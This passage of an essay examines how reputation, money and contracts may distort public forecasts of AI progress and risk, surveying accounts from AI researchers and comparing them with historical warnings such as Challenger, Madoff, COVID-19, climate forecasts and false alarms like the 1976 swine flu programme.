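Applying these findings to people who forecast AI is an inference. Nobody has measured *L* and *G* for them, and they wait much longer to find out whether they were right than economists who predict next year's growth.

A young academic is probably in a similar position to an inexperienced stock analyst. Hiring and grant committees may remember an eccentric forecast, while a late date that most of the field shares is safe. Eminent academics have more freedom. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* models why a high reputation should reduce herding, because it makes people more confident in their own evidence and protects them if things turn out badly. This could help explain why some early signatories of the 2023 letters, such as Hinton and Bengio, were already famous.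 But Lamont's older economists were both bolder and less accurate, so eminence alone is not a reason to believe a bold forecast.

Models of herding and contests don't capture the incentives of company founders, whom investors may reward directly for optimism. In the nearest parallel, Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* found that among equally accurate stock analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts who covered shares that their own firm was helping to sell. A founder who forecasts AGI within two years can raise money on the forecast long before anyone can check it. Listeners who know roughly how large the bias is can correct for it, much as Todd suggests stretching company leaders' estimates of six months to as many as 18. The incentive to be optimistic less easily explains why founders warn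 that their products might cause human extinction, since such warnings can also bring regulation.

Concern for reputation can push safety researchers toward earlier or later forecasts, depending on whose opinion they value. To the general public, a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 is taking a risk by making an unusual claim. Among colleagues who mostly expect AGI around then, a forecast of 2060 stands out more, and a researcher who wrongly predicts 2028 will have made the same mistake as many others.

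Pundits may get publicity whether or not their forecasts are right. Laster and colleagues call this the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card file in which journalists once kept telephone numbers. A reporter who wants an extreme view calls someone known for holding it, so permanent optimists and pessimists keep getting calls. A commentator known for saying that AI has hit a wall, or that disaster is a year away, would lose this advantage by moving towards the middle. If the hypothesis is right, such people will keep making errors in the same direction without revising their views. The AI 2027 team moved its dates later and then earlier, so its members do not fit this pattern well.

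### Forecasters with a prize for accuracy

Fear for their reputations cannot fully explain why people underestimated AI, because participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated it, even though they were rewarded for accuracy. If the tournament worked like a winner-takes-all contest, they would be expected to have exaggerated their forecasts.

Todd's forecasts are also hard to explain with the theory. He had already argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, so a high forecast for AI's progress in mathematics could hardly have embarrassed him, yet his forecasts were far too low.

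A group's average forecast can also lag behind the evidence even when every member is honest. Marinovic and colleagues explain that each person gives some weight to what everybody already knows, so an average of many forecasts counts that shared starting point too heavily. If 100 of the forecasters who start from 2050 have separate pieces of evidence that on average point to 2030, and each rightly gives the private evidence only half the weight, their average forecast is 2040. Someone who could see all 100 pieces of evidence would give the starting point a weight of only one in 101 and would forecast 2030. Bordalo and colleagues found this pattern in economic forecasts, where the consensus underreacts to news although individuals overreact.

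The effect is probably smaller for AI, because forecasters mostly read the same papers and test results. It also does not excuse individuals who were badly wrong. But it means a slow-moving consensus does not prove that anyone is hiding a belief.

Reputation may still have affected the tournament indirectly, because its participants relied partly on AI researchers' public statements. If those researchers had kept quiet about short timelines to protect their careers, even an honest forecaster would have started from a date that was too late.

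### Paying people to be honest

Forecasting tournaments try to make honest reporting the best strategy by using proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and log rules. Under the Brier rule, someone who believes *q* but states *p* adds (*p* − *q*)² to their expected penalty. Someone who believes 50% but states either 10% or 90% therefore adds 0.16. If the score is all that counts, *L* and *G* no longer matter.

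However, the organisers have to pay people for their own scores, not their rank. Suppose that 100 people all believe an event has a 10% chance, and only the best score wins a prize. If everyone answers honestly, they tie and each gets a hundredth of the prize. Anyone who says 11% instead has a 10% chance of winning the whole prize, because they win if the event happens. Saying 9% is better still, because it wins if the event does not happen, which has a 90% chance.

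Scoring rules also cannot stop forecasters from worrying about an outside audience, so some surveys keep them anonymous. The Philadelphia survey identifies each forecaster by a code number, which lets researchers follow a person's record without knowing the name. The economist Dean Croushore argued in 1993 that anonymity lets people take an extreme position they believe in without feeling pressure to conform. He also noted the drawback that nobody can claim credit for a good forecast or be held to account for a bad one. Anonymity removes both *G* and *L*, which gives forecasters less reason to work hard on their answers.

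Anonymity may not change forecasts much in practice. Marinovic and colleagues report that forecasters often seem to send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for publication, either for convenience or because they fear the editor would notice a difference. Forecasts in the anonymous Philadelphia survey were more spread out than those in a survey that printed names. Forecasters may have felt freer to disagree, or they may have exaggerated more.

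Scoring rules give forecasters very little incentive to be honest about distant events. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in a given year but says 1% to avoid ridicule adds only 0.0016 to their expected Brier penalty, so a fairly small embarrassment can outweigh the penalty. Delay weakens the incentive further. At 5% interest, a reward of $1,000 payable in 2050 is worth about $310 today, and less to someone who expects AI to have made money irrelevant by then.

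Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Forecasts can be rewarded only if humanity survives, so forecasters maximise their expected payment by giving a 0% chance of extinction, whatever they believe. Organisers can still ask for forecasts of extinction and hope they are honest, but they cannot use a scoring rule to reward honesty.

Organisers have tried to get around the delay by scoring something they can observe sooner. One method is to trust people who do well on short-term questions, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Another is to ask people to predict what a panel will later think, as LEAP does for AGI, but this rewards them for anticipating the group's opinion. A panelist who expects AGI in 2032, but expects most colleagues to admit it only in 2036, would score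 best by answering 2036.

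## What people in AI report about speaking publicly

Models of reputation show why forecasters might say something other than what they believe. Several people who work on AI have described feeling reputational pressure, and most of them say it led them to stay quiet or soften their words. Accusations of exaggeration are just as common, but they usually come from critics, since few people admit to exaggerating.

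### Embarrassment, caution and loyalty

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the lunatic fringe. Even when DeepMind began, he said, the subject drew a lot of eye-rolling at conferences. The ridicule did not stop him from publicly giving AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2028. People whom ridicule did silence are much less likely to have founded a famous company and given interviews.

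Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario stopped at 2026. When he announced AI 2027 four years later, he said he had meant to continue to AGI but had "chickened out". He did not say what had scared him. It could have been ridicule, or the difficulty of forecasting an intelligence explosion, which would be a good reason to stop. OpenAI then hired him, and according to *Introducing AI 2027*, he was limited in what he could speculate about publicly while he worked there. He therefore had at least two different reasons for the delay, and his readers could not have told them apart.

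When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at age 75, he said he wanted to stop considering how his warnings affected the company. He also said Google had acted very responsibly. By his account, he had held back out of loyalty, and nobody had ordered him to keep quiet.

Hinton has since given very different estimates of the danger. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him from April 2024 putting the existential risk at "more than 50%". Hinton has explained that his lower figures make allowance for the opinions of other experts, many of whom are less worried than he is, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that he tells officials less than he believes.

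Allowing for another expert's view can change an estimate a lot. One standard way to combine two probabilities is to multiply their odds and take the square root. If one expert says 55%, which is odds of 11 to 9, and another says 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99, the combined odds are √(11/9 × 1/99) = 1/9, or a probability of 10%. The first expert could therefore honestly give 55% as a personal impression and 10% as advice.

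Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote on X that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear in private (post reproduced in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

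If Coxon is right, executives express more concern in private than in public, which is what one would expect from social pressure but not from commercial incentives. However, he did not name the executives or give examples of what they said. Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, so at least one executive was willing to voice some of this concern openly.

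### Contracts and secrets

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred anyone who signed from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

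The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names. They pointed out that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, whereas no law yet dealt with many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

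1. Companies would neither enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks nor punish such criticism by withholding money that staff have earned.
2. They would give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff criticise risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who released confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

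These agreements are the strongest evidence that anyone has discouraged warnings, because they are in writing and OpenAI admitted to them. But they covered only former employees' criticism of OpenAI, and they did not stop anyone from forecasting that AGI would arrive in 2027.

Ordinary confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle to a persuasive forecast. An employee may be free to say that superintelligence is near but not to describe the unreleased system that led them to think so, so a well-founded warning can sound like a guess. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings from Anthropic's staff vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". METR had a similar problem when Anthropic removed from the published assessment the evidence that METR had found most informative.

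### Why few safety researchers called for a pause

By late 2026, some people in AI safety were asking why so few of them had called for a halt to AI development years earlier. Some campaigners blame dishonesty, saying that many safety researchers privately want a halt but avoid saying so publicly to keep their influence with companies and officials. The campaigners rely on private conversations, so outsiders cannot check how many researchers this describes.

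Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives a reason for the early silence other than concern for reputation. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely. They prepared instead for a world in which companies kept racing, and a careful company with a lead of a few months might use it to make its AI safe. After ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, a pause looked more achievable and more people began to work for one. If he is right, people stayed silent partly because they thought a pause was politically unrealistic, and the reaction to ChatGPT showed that they had been too pessimistic.

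Other participants in the debate gave further reasons for not speaking publicly. Some researchers had hoped to build safe AI themselves. Some feared that a campaign would draw attention to ideas that could speed up dangerous work, and others, influenced by Paul Christiano, were less pessimistic about making advanced AI safe. One participant suspected that such considerations had mostly acted as unspoken limits on the options people considered. People could not report such limits even if they wanted to be candid.

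The recent accounts also disagree about which opinion is awkward to hold. Alexander, who wants a fallback plan in case a pause can't be agreed, complains that older members of the safety community now scorn the idea and that newer ones suspect a trick by people who want faster AI. Ten days later, Katja Grace (2026) described nearly the opposite in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She wrote that the "sophisticated and worldly position" among the people around her was to worry about over-regulation, while she thought it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, and calls this view severely underrated in his own community. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

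All three writers feel outnumbered, perhaps because they move in different circles or because each notices opponents more than allies. Either way, feeling outnumbered is poor evidence of which view is unpopular.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that AI progress might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

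The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI, so for many employees, signing meant agreeing with the boss. Signing also committed nobody to stopping. In an online discussion of whether company staff would publicly favour a global stop, one participant doubted that even 50 would. The gap between that guess and the 1,171 who signed probably has more to do with what people were asked to support than with their courage.

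### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics of AI companies say that frightening forecasts help sell AI to investors by making it seem powerful. VandeHei and Allen report a second charge, that the companies want regulation that only established firms could afford to follow. A third charge is that talk of apocalypse distracts from harm AI is already doing. According to Wennerberg, the technology critic Paris Marx thinks such talk serves to minimise more ordinary problems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two fellow researchers similarly argued that the open letter of March 2023, by focusing on imagined future minds, drew attention away from exploited workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

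On 26 October 2026, seven weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which gave critics another reason for suspicion. Its founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. This weakens the argument that they want to get rich, but it does not reduce the company's need for investment.

Critics also doubt company leaders' sincerity because of how those leaders behave. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asks why researchers who believe their company's products might wipe out humanity aren't "ripping the wires out of the walls". The board member in the title is Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI foundation's board. Someone who expects other companies to build the technology anyway could reasonably stay and try to make it safer. But the same argument would justify almost any well-paid job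 at an AI company, so it is weak evidence that the person is sincere.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as writing that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because AI would bring great benefits. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei seems to feel obliged to open every essay with AI's great potential. A chief executive who warns the public also has to reassure investors and customers, so commercial pressure can soften a warning as well as inflate it.

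### Warnings from people who gave up money

People without a commercial stake have given the same warnings, and some gave up a stake to do so. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested (became his outright). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and shares vest after six. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after many years, presumably with their shares already vested.

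Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If warnings about AI raise the value of every leading AI company, he still stands to gain from his own warnings. His short time at Anthropic also limits what he could have seen there. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives his time at the lab as three years in its headline, but that probably includes his time at OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, and that he worried about what competition would lead it to do later.

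If the incentive explanation is right, people should become more cautious once they no longer profit from excitement about AI. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Hinton all became more outspoken after leaving their companies. However, the most worried employees are also the most likely to resign in protest and talk to reporters, so these three cases don't show how a typical employee's forecast changes after leaving. They are still strong evidence against the claim that the warnings are only marketing that nobody at the companies believes.

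Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while keeping his job and his stake in the company. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it pursue the goals people intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. Such an admission would not help sell most products, but it may still impress an investor who cares only about how powerful the technology will be.

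Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, point out that company leaders could be trying to fool the public about AI even if AI really is dangerous. The leaders' commercial motive is a reason to discount what they say, but it does not make AI less dangerous. Sceptics still need an argument about the technology, and believers need evidence beyond the claims of people who own shares in AI companies.

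### How the odds are worded

Mills reports that Coxon's posts got more than 115 million views within a day or so. But the warnings that followed were short, and other people changed their meaning as they passed them on.

Hubinger wrote on the night of Coxon's resignation that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger announced this like a fun little fact, as if mentioning that many Anthropic employees enjoy *Magic: The Gathering*. The exclamation mark is jarring, but Wennerberg leaves out the post's sentence about having no plan, and that sentence makes the post read more like a confession.

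Hubinger also said that current risks are low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). He had explained how he could hold both views in a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, where he was "quite positive" about the alignment of existing models but very worried about future ones. He had adapted the essay from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, so unless he removed something important, he was making much the same case publicly as he had inside the company.

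Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, gave his estimate in November in a long post about the AI Futures Project's new forecast. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI misalignment would prevent people from going about life normally within a year. He included death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war, so his figure for extinction alone must be lower. Wennerberg finds the threat buried in paragraphs of dry qualifiers. Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, wondered what could be going on in the mind of someone who expected an apocalypse and responded with a long, carefully worded post.

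Some qualifiers are part of the forecast. Christiano told an audience in November that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about even. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports another of his estimates, a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That estimate is about what AI will be able to do, so Christiano could consistently think an actual overthrow much less likely.

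| Speaker | Original claim | How others reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade | VandeHei and Allen say he and two colleagues warned of "this decade"; Samrat X and Sharma credit the figure to Coxon |
| Shlegeris | About 20% chance that AI misalignment ends normal life within a year | Wilkins attributes almost the same words to Christiano |
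| Christiano | Even chance of a takeover if companies build AI as fast as they can | Wilkins opens with a coin toss "over the next year or so" and no condition |

Wilkins probably made a mistake in attributing the 20% sentence to Christiano, because Wennerberg had quoted it as Shlegeris's five days earlier. The other changes matter more. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030. If the 50% chance of a takeover applies only to the fastest route, slowing down could reduce it, which is the main practical point of the warning. Readers who laugh at the shortened versions may be rejecting claims that the original speakers didn't make.

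### Asking the same people twice

These accounts show that people have felt pressure to keep quiet and that one company wrote it into contracts. They do not show how common the pressure is, because the number of people who felt none is unknown. The accounts are also lopsided, because people would rather say that they bravely spoke up than admit that they exaggerated to raise money. A shortage of such admissions from company founders therefore does not show that they feel no pressure to exaggerate.

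A better study would compare what the same people say anonymously and under their own names. Researchers could ask a random sample of people who work on AI, in universities and companies, for the probability that a precisely defined milestone will arrive by 2030, 2035 and 2050. An independent organisation would collect the answers and keep them from employers. Some months later, it would ask the same people for a forecast to publish under their names. Half the sample would give the named forecast first, so that the effect of any news between the two rounds would not be mistaken for an effect of anonymity.

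If people name earlier dates anonymously than they do publicly, they are holding back in public, and if they name later dates, they feel pressure to sound bold. Refusals to publish a forecast would also be informative, because people who answer only anonymously may be the most alarmed or the most sceptical.

The researchers would have to report results separately for each kind of employer. If academics publicly add three years to their true forecasts and company staff subtract three, the average for an evenly divided sample would show no distortion. They would also need a fairly large sample. Suppose they asked each person once, randomly assigning them to answer anonymously or by name, and 60% of the anonymous group but only 50% of the named group expected AGI by 2035. They would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Three times as many company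 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Anonymous forecasts could help test whether money shapes what AI employees believe, as well as what they say. Researchers could collect forecasts before employees' shares vest and again after they sell them, and compare the changes with those in the forecasts of colleagues who still hold their shares. If money does shape belief, the sellers' forecasts should move to later dates.

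## How early warnings fared in other fields

Nobody can yet say whether the people who warn about superintelligence are right. In other fields, many warnings have already proved right or wrong, and official inquiries have sometimes recorded who heard them and why those people did not act.

### Three warnings that proved right

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal properly. The engineers wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest launch so far. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's executives then overruled their own engineers. Challenger took off at 36°F, a joint leaked burning gas, and all seven people aboard died.

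The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the contractor, Thiokol, had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. Managers below them had heard the warning but had not passed it on. The commission thought the officials would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

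Those managers had a reason to doubt it. Hot gas had damaged seals on a launch at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F, so temperature did not seem to matter. But they were looking only at flights with damage, and the full record supported the engineers much more strongly than the case they presented that night. When the Commission counted every flight, it found damage on all four with seals at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of finding damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about one in 300.

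In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why damaged seals had stopped alarming people. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the seals. When it did and the shuttle came home safely, engineers studied the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it and began treating that much damage as normal. Slightly worse damage on a later flight then seemed like a small change. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The Presidential Commission judged the same history more harshly, saying that people had failed first to recognise the problem and then to fix it. Vaughan argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives, and that the engineers who objected had themselves approved earlier flights. If she is right, the warning could have failed even if nobody had feared ridicule.

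Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, spent years warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about the investment manager Bernard Madoff. Madoff reported steady profits whether markets rose or fell. Markopolos told Congress that he had needed four hours to work out that the figures could not be real, according to The Washington Times (2009). In December 2008 Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money.

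From 1992 on, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who was running a Ponzi scheme. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reports that the agency dismissed Harry Markopolos's complaints in 2000 and 2001 and never "truly analyzed" the one he made in 2005. Two SEC teams investigated Madoff without knowing about each other until he told them. Senator Charles Grassley blamed a "culture of deference toward the Wall Street elite", which would be a social reason for ignoring the warnings. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff's work.

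Some SEC staff discounted Harry Markopolos's warnings about Bernard Madoff because Markopolos was a competitor who might want a reward. That was a fair reason not to take his word, but they could have checked his claim by asking the clearing house that records share trades whether Madoff had made any. People who distrust AI companies' warnings have no equally simple way to check them.

In the first weeks of COVID-19, Chinese authorities punished people for warning about the disease. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that patients at his hospital had an illness resembling SARS. Police made him sign a statement that his comments were false. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and Li died of COVID-19 in February.

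China's lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020 was widely reported, yet many governments elsewhere did little until March. They had some reason for doubt, because health workers had contained SARS in 2003 and the 2009 flu pandemic had been milder than feared. But in early February President Trump privately told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than severe flu, while in public he compared it to ordinary flu. He later told Woodward that he had played it down to avoid a panic. Where cases were doubling every three days, each week of delay multiplied them by about five.

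Experts had been predicting a pandemic for decades before Covid-19. Big Think lists a 2007 review by researchers in Hong Kong, who warned about markets in southern China, and a 1994 book by the journalist Laurie Garrett. But a government could believe these warnings and still not know in January 2020 that the pandemic had begun.

### What ignored experts have in common

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, had noticed how often an investigation after a disaster turned up an expert who saw it coming. He and R. P. Eddy looked for a pattern in such cases in their book *Warnings* (2017). In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke explains that they call these experts Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Madoff's fraud. NDU Press (2017) describes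 the result as a guide with 24 factors for identifying future disasters. The factors fall into four groups, as Clarke told Big Think:

- The warner is typically an expert who relies on data. Clarke said in a talk reported by MIT News that Cassandras ask other experts to prove them wrong, and none can.
- The danger has often never happened before, or sounds too ridiculous to believe.
- The audience has too many other problems to deal with, or nobody in it is clearly responsible for this one.
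- The critics include other experts, so a decision-maker who asks who else believes the warning hears that few do.

These features help identify true warnings only if they are rarer among false ones. Suppose that one warning in ten is right, and that 90% of the people behind true warnings have data and invite criticism. If 80% of the people behind false warnings do the same, a warning with these features has only an 11% chance of being right. If 20% do, the chance is 33%. Clarke and Eddy did not collect a matching set of false alarms, so their cases don't reveal whether the real figure is closer to 80% or 20%.

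Someone who was right about one danger can be wrong about the next. *Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, includes the bank analyst Meredith Whitney among experts whose correct warnings were ignored. She was right about Citigroup's troubles in 2007, but in 2010 she wrongly predicted that American cities and counties would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. The book also names seven people whose warnings were still undecided when it was published, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI and Laurie Garrett, whose warning about pandemics was borne out by COVID-19 within three years.

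### Climate scientists and drama

Expert panels can also play down a danger in their own reports. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to do this, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies that had compared forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, with what happened:

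| IPCC report | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Temperature and sea level | Both rose less than the central forecast |
| 2001 | Sea level rises by less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| 2001 | Temperature | Rose by 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the forecast range |
| 2007 | Summer sea ice in the Arctic | Shrank faster than in any of the models |

Brysse and colleagues argue that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica had begun to flow into the sea faster than models predicted. The IPCC left any further speeding up out of its numerical forecast, with a caveat, and predicted that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Some individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.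 Several scientists who wrote the IPCC report said they had made the best judgement possible with the evidence they had.

Scientists had also seen NASA criticized for an apparent false alarm. In February 1992 the agency warned that a large hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". NASA had said only that a hole could form, and one did in 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse's team that scientists' own best guesses about climate change were often more pessimistic than the ones the IPCC published. Social pressure would produce this kind of gap between private and public views, although Shanklin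 is only one witness.

Gavin (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, calls these examples "weak tea". He thinks they show that scientists prefer what they can calculate, rather than that they fear drama. He also points to scientists who made dramatic forecasts on thin evidence, including one of imminent global cooling in 2008. He complains that the theory that scientists are reticent is hard to disprove, since nobody expects reticent scientists to admit it. Stefan, a fellow scientist, replied in the comments that such bold forecasters are exceptions, that colleagues ridicule people who take such risks, and that a text written by consensus tends towards what everyone can accept.

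The table is also a small sample. Brysse and colleagues count two of the reviews they rely on as independent, but the reviews used much of the same data and the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf helped write both. The IPCC's 2013 report found an error in the other direction, since 111 of 114 model runs had shown more warming between 1998 and 2012 than thermometers recorded. There is fairly good evidence that the IPCC underestimated sea level rise, but much weaker evidence that climate scientists understate danger in general. AI researchers also underestimated progress when their median date for AI solving a famous mathematical problem was about 30 years too late. Researchers in both fields could have made these underestimates without holding anything back.

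### Two false alarms

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account, as David Sencer was director of the Center for Disease Control. His staff argued in their proposal that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. The programme cost $137 million. The mild pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. If the vaccine could have prevented all of that loss, the programme was worth its price as long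 as the chance of a similar pandemic was above 3.5%. If it could have prevented half, the threshold was 7%.

The pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases in total. Sencer lost his job. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the affair set off an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination".

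Sencer and Millar still think it "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". But the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it, as one member of the advisory committee had suggested. Sencer feared that distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who wrote the official study for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1978), criticised officials for deciding more than they had to and for not planning when to reconsider. They also found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic anywhere from 2% to 20% but had not given the decision-makers these numbers. Making the vaccine was easier to defend than injecting it before the virus was known to be spreading between people outside Fort Dix.

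The biologist Paul Ehrlich gave a much more confident warning. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens by declaring that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" whatever anyone does. Famines killed a few million people that decade, but new crop varieties and more fertiliser raised harvests faster than the population grew. The book sold millions of copies, and Ehrlich was a regular guest on the *Tonight Show*. Fear of overpopulation also helped governments justify coercion, most notoriously in India, where officials pressed millions of people into sterilisation in the mid-1970s.

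In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered Ehrlich a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and bought, on paper, $200 worth of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

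Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon tested metal prices over one decade, though many people treat it as a verdict on Ehrlich's whole outlook. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900. His failed forecast of famine is much stronger evidence against him, because it was about the danger itself and had a deadline. Ehrlich nevertheless said in 2009 that *The Population Bomb* had been too optimistic.

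### The millennium bug

Sometimes the outcome does not show whether a warning was right. In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read the year as 1900, a problem known as Y2K. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong, either because the repairs prevented a disaster or because the warning was a false alarm.

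The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin argued that if repairs had prevented a catastrophe, the countries and small businesses that prepared little should have suffered one, and they had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these places depended less on computers and used software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. The most important repairs were probably necessary, but much of the spending probably was not. If people slow AI development and no disaster follows, critics will likewise argue that the slowdown was unnecessary.

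### What false alarms do to listeners

Tornado forecasters in the United States issue enough warnings for researchers to measure the effects of false alarms. About three-quarters of the warnings are false, meaning no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different shares of false warnings. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, similar tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more.

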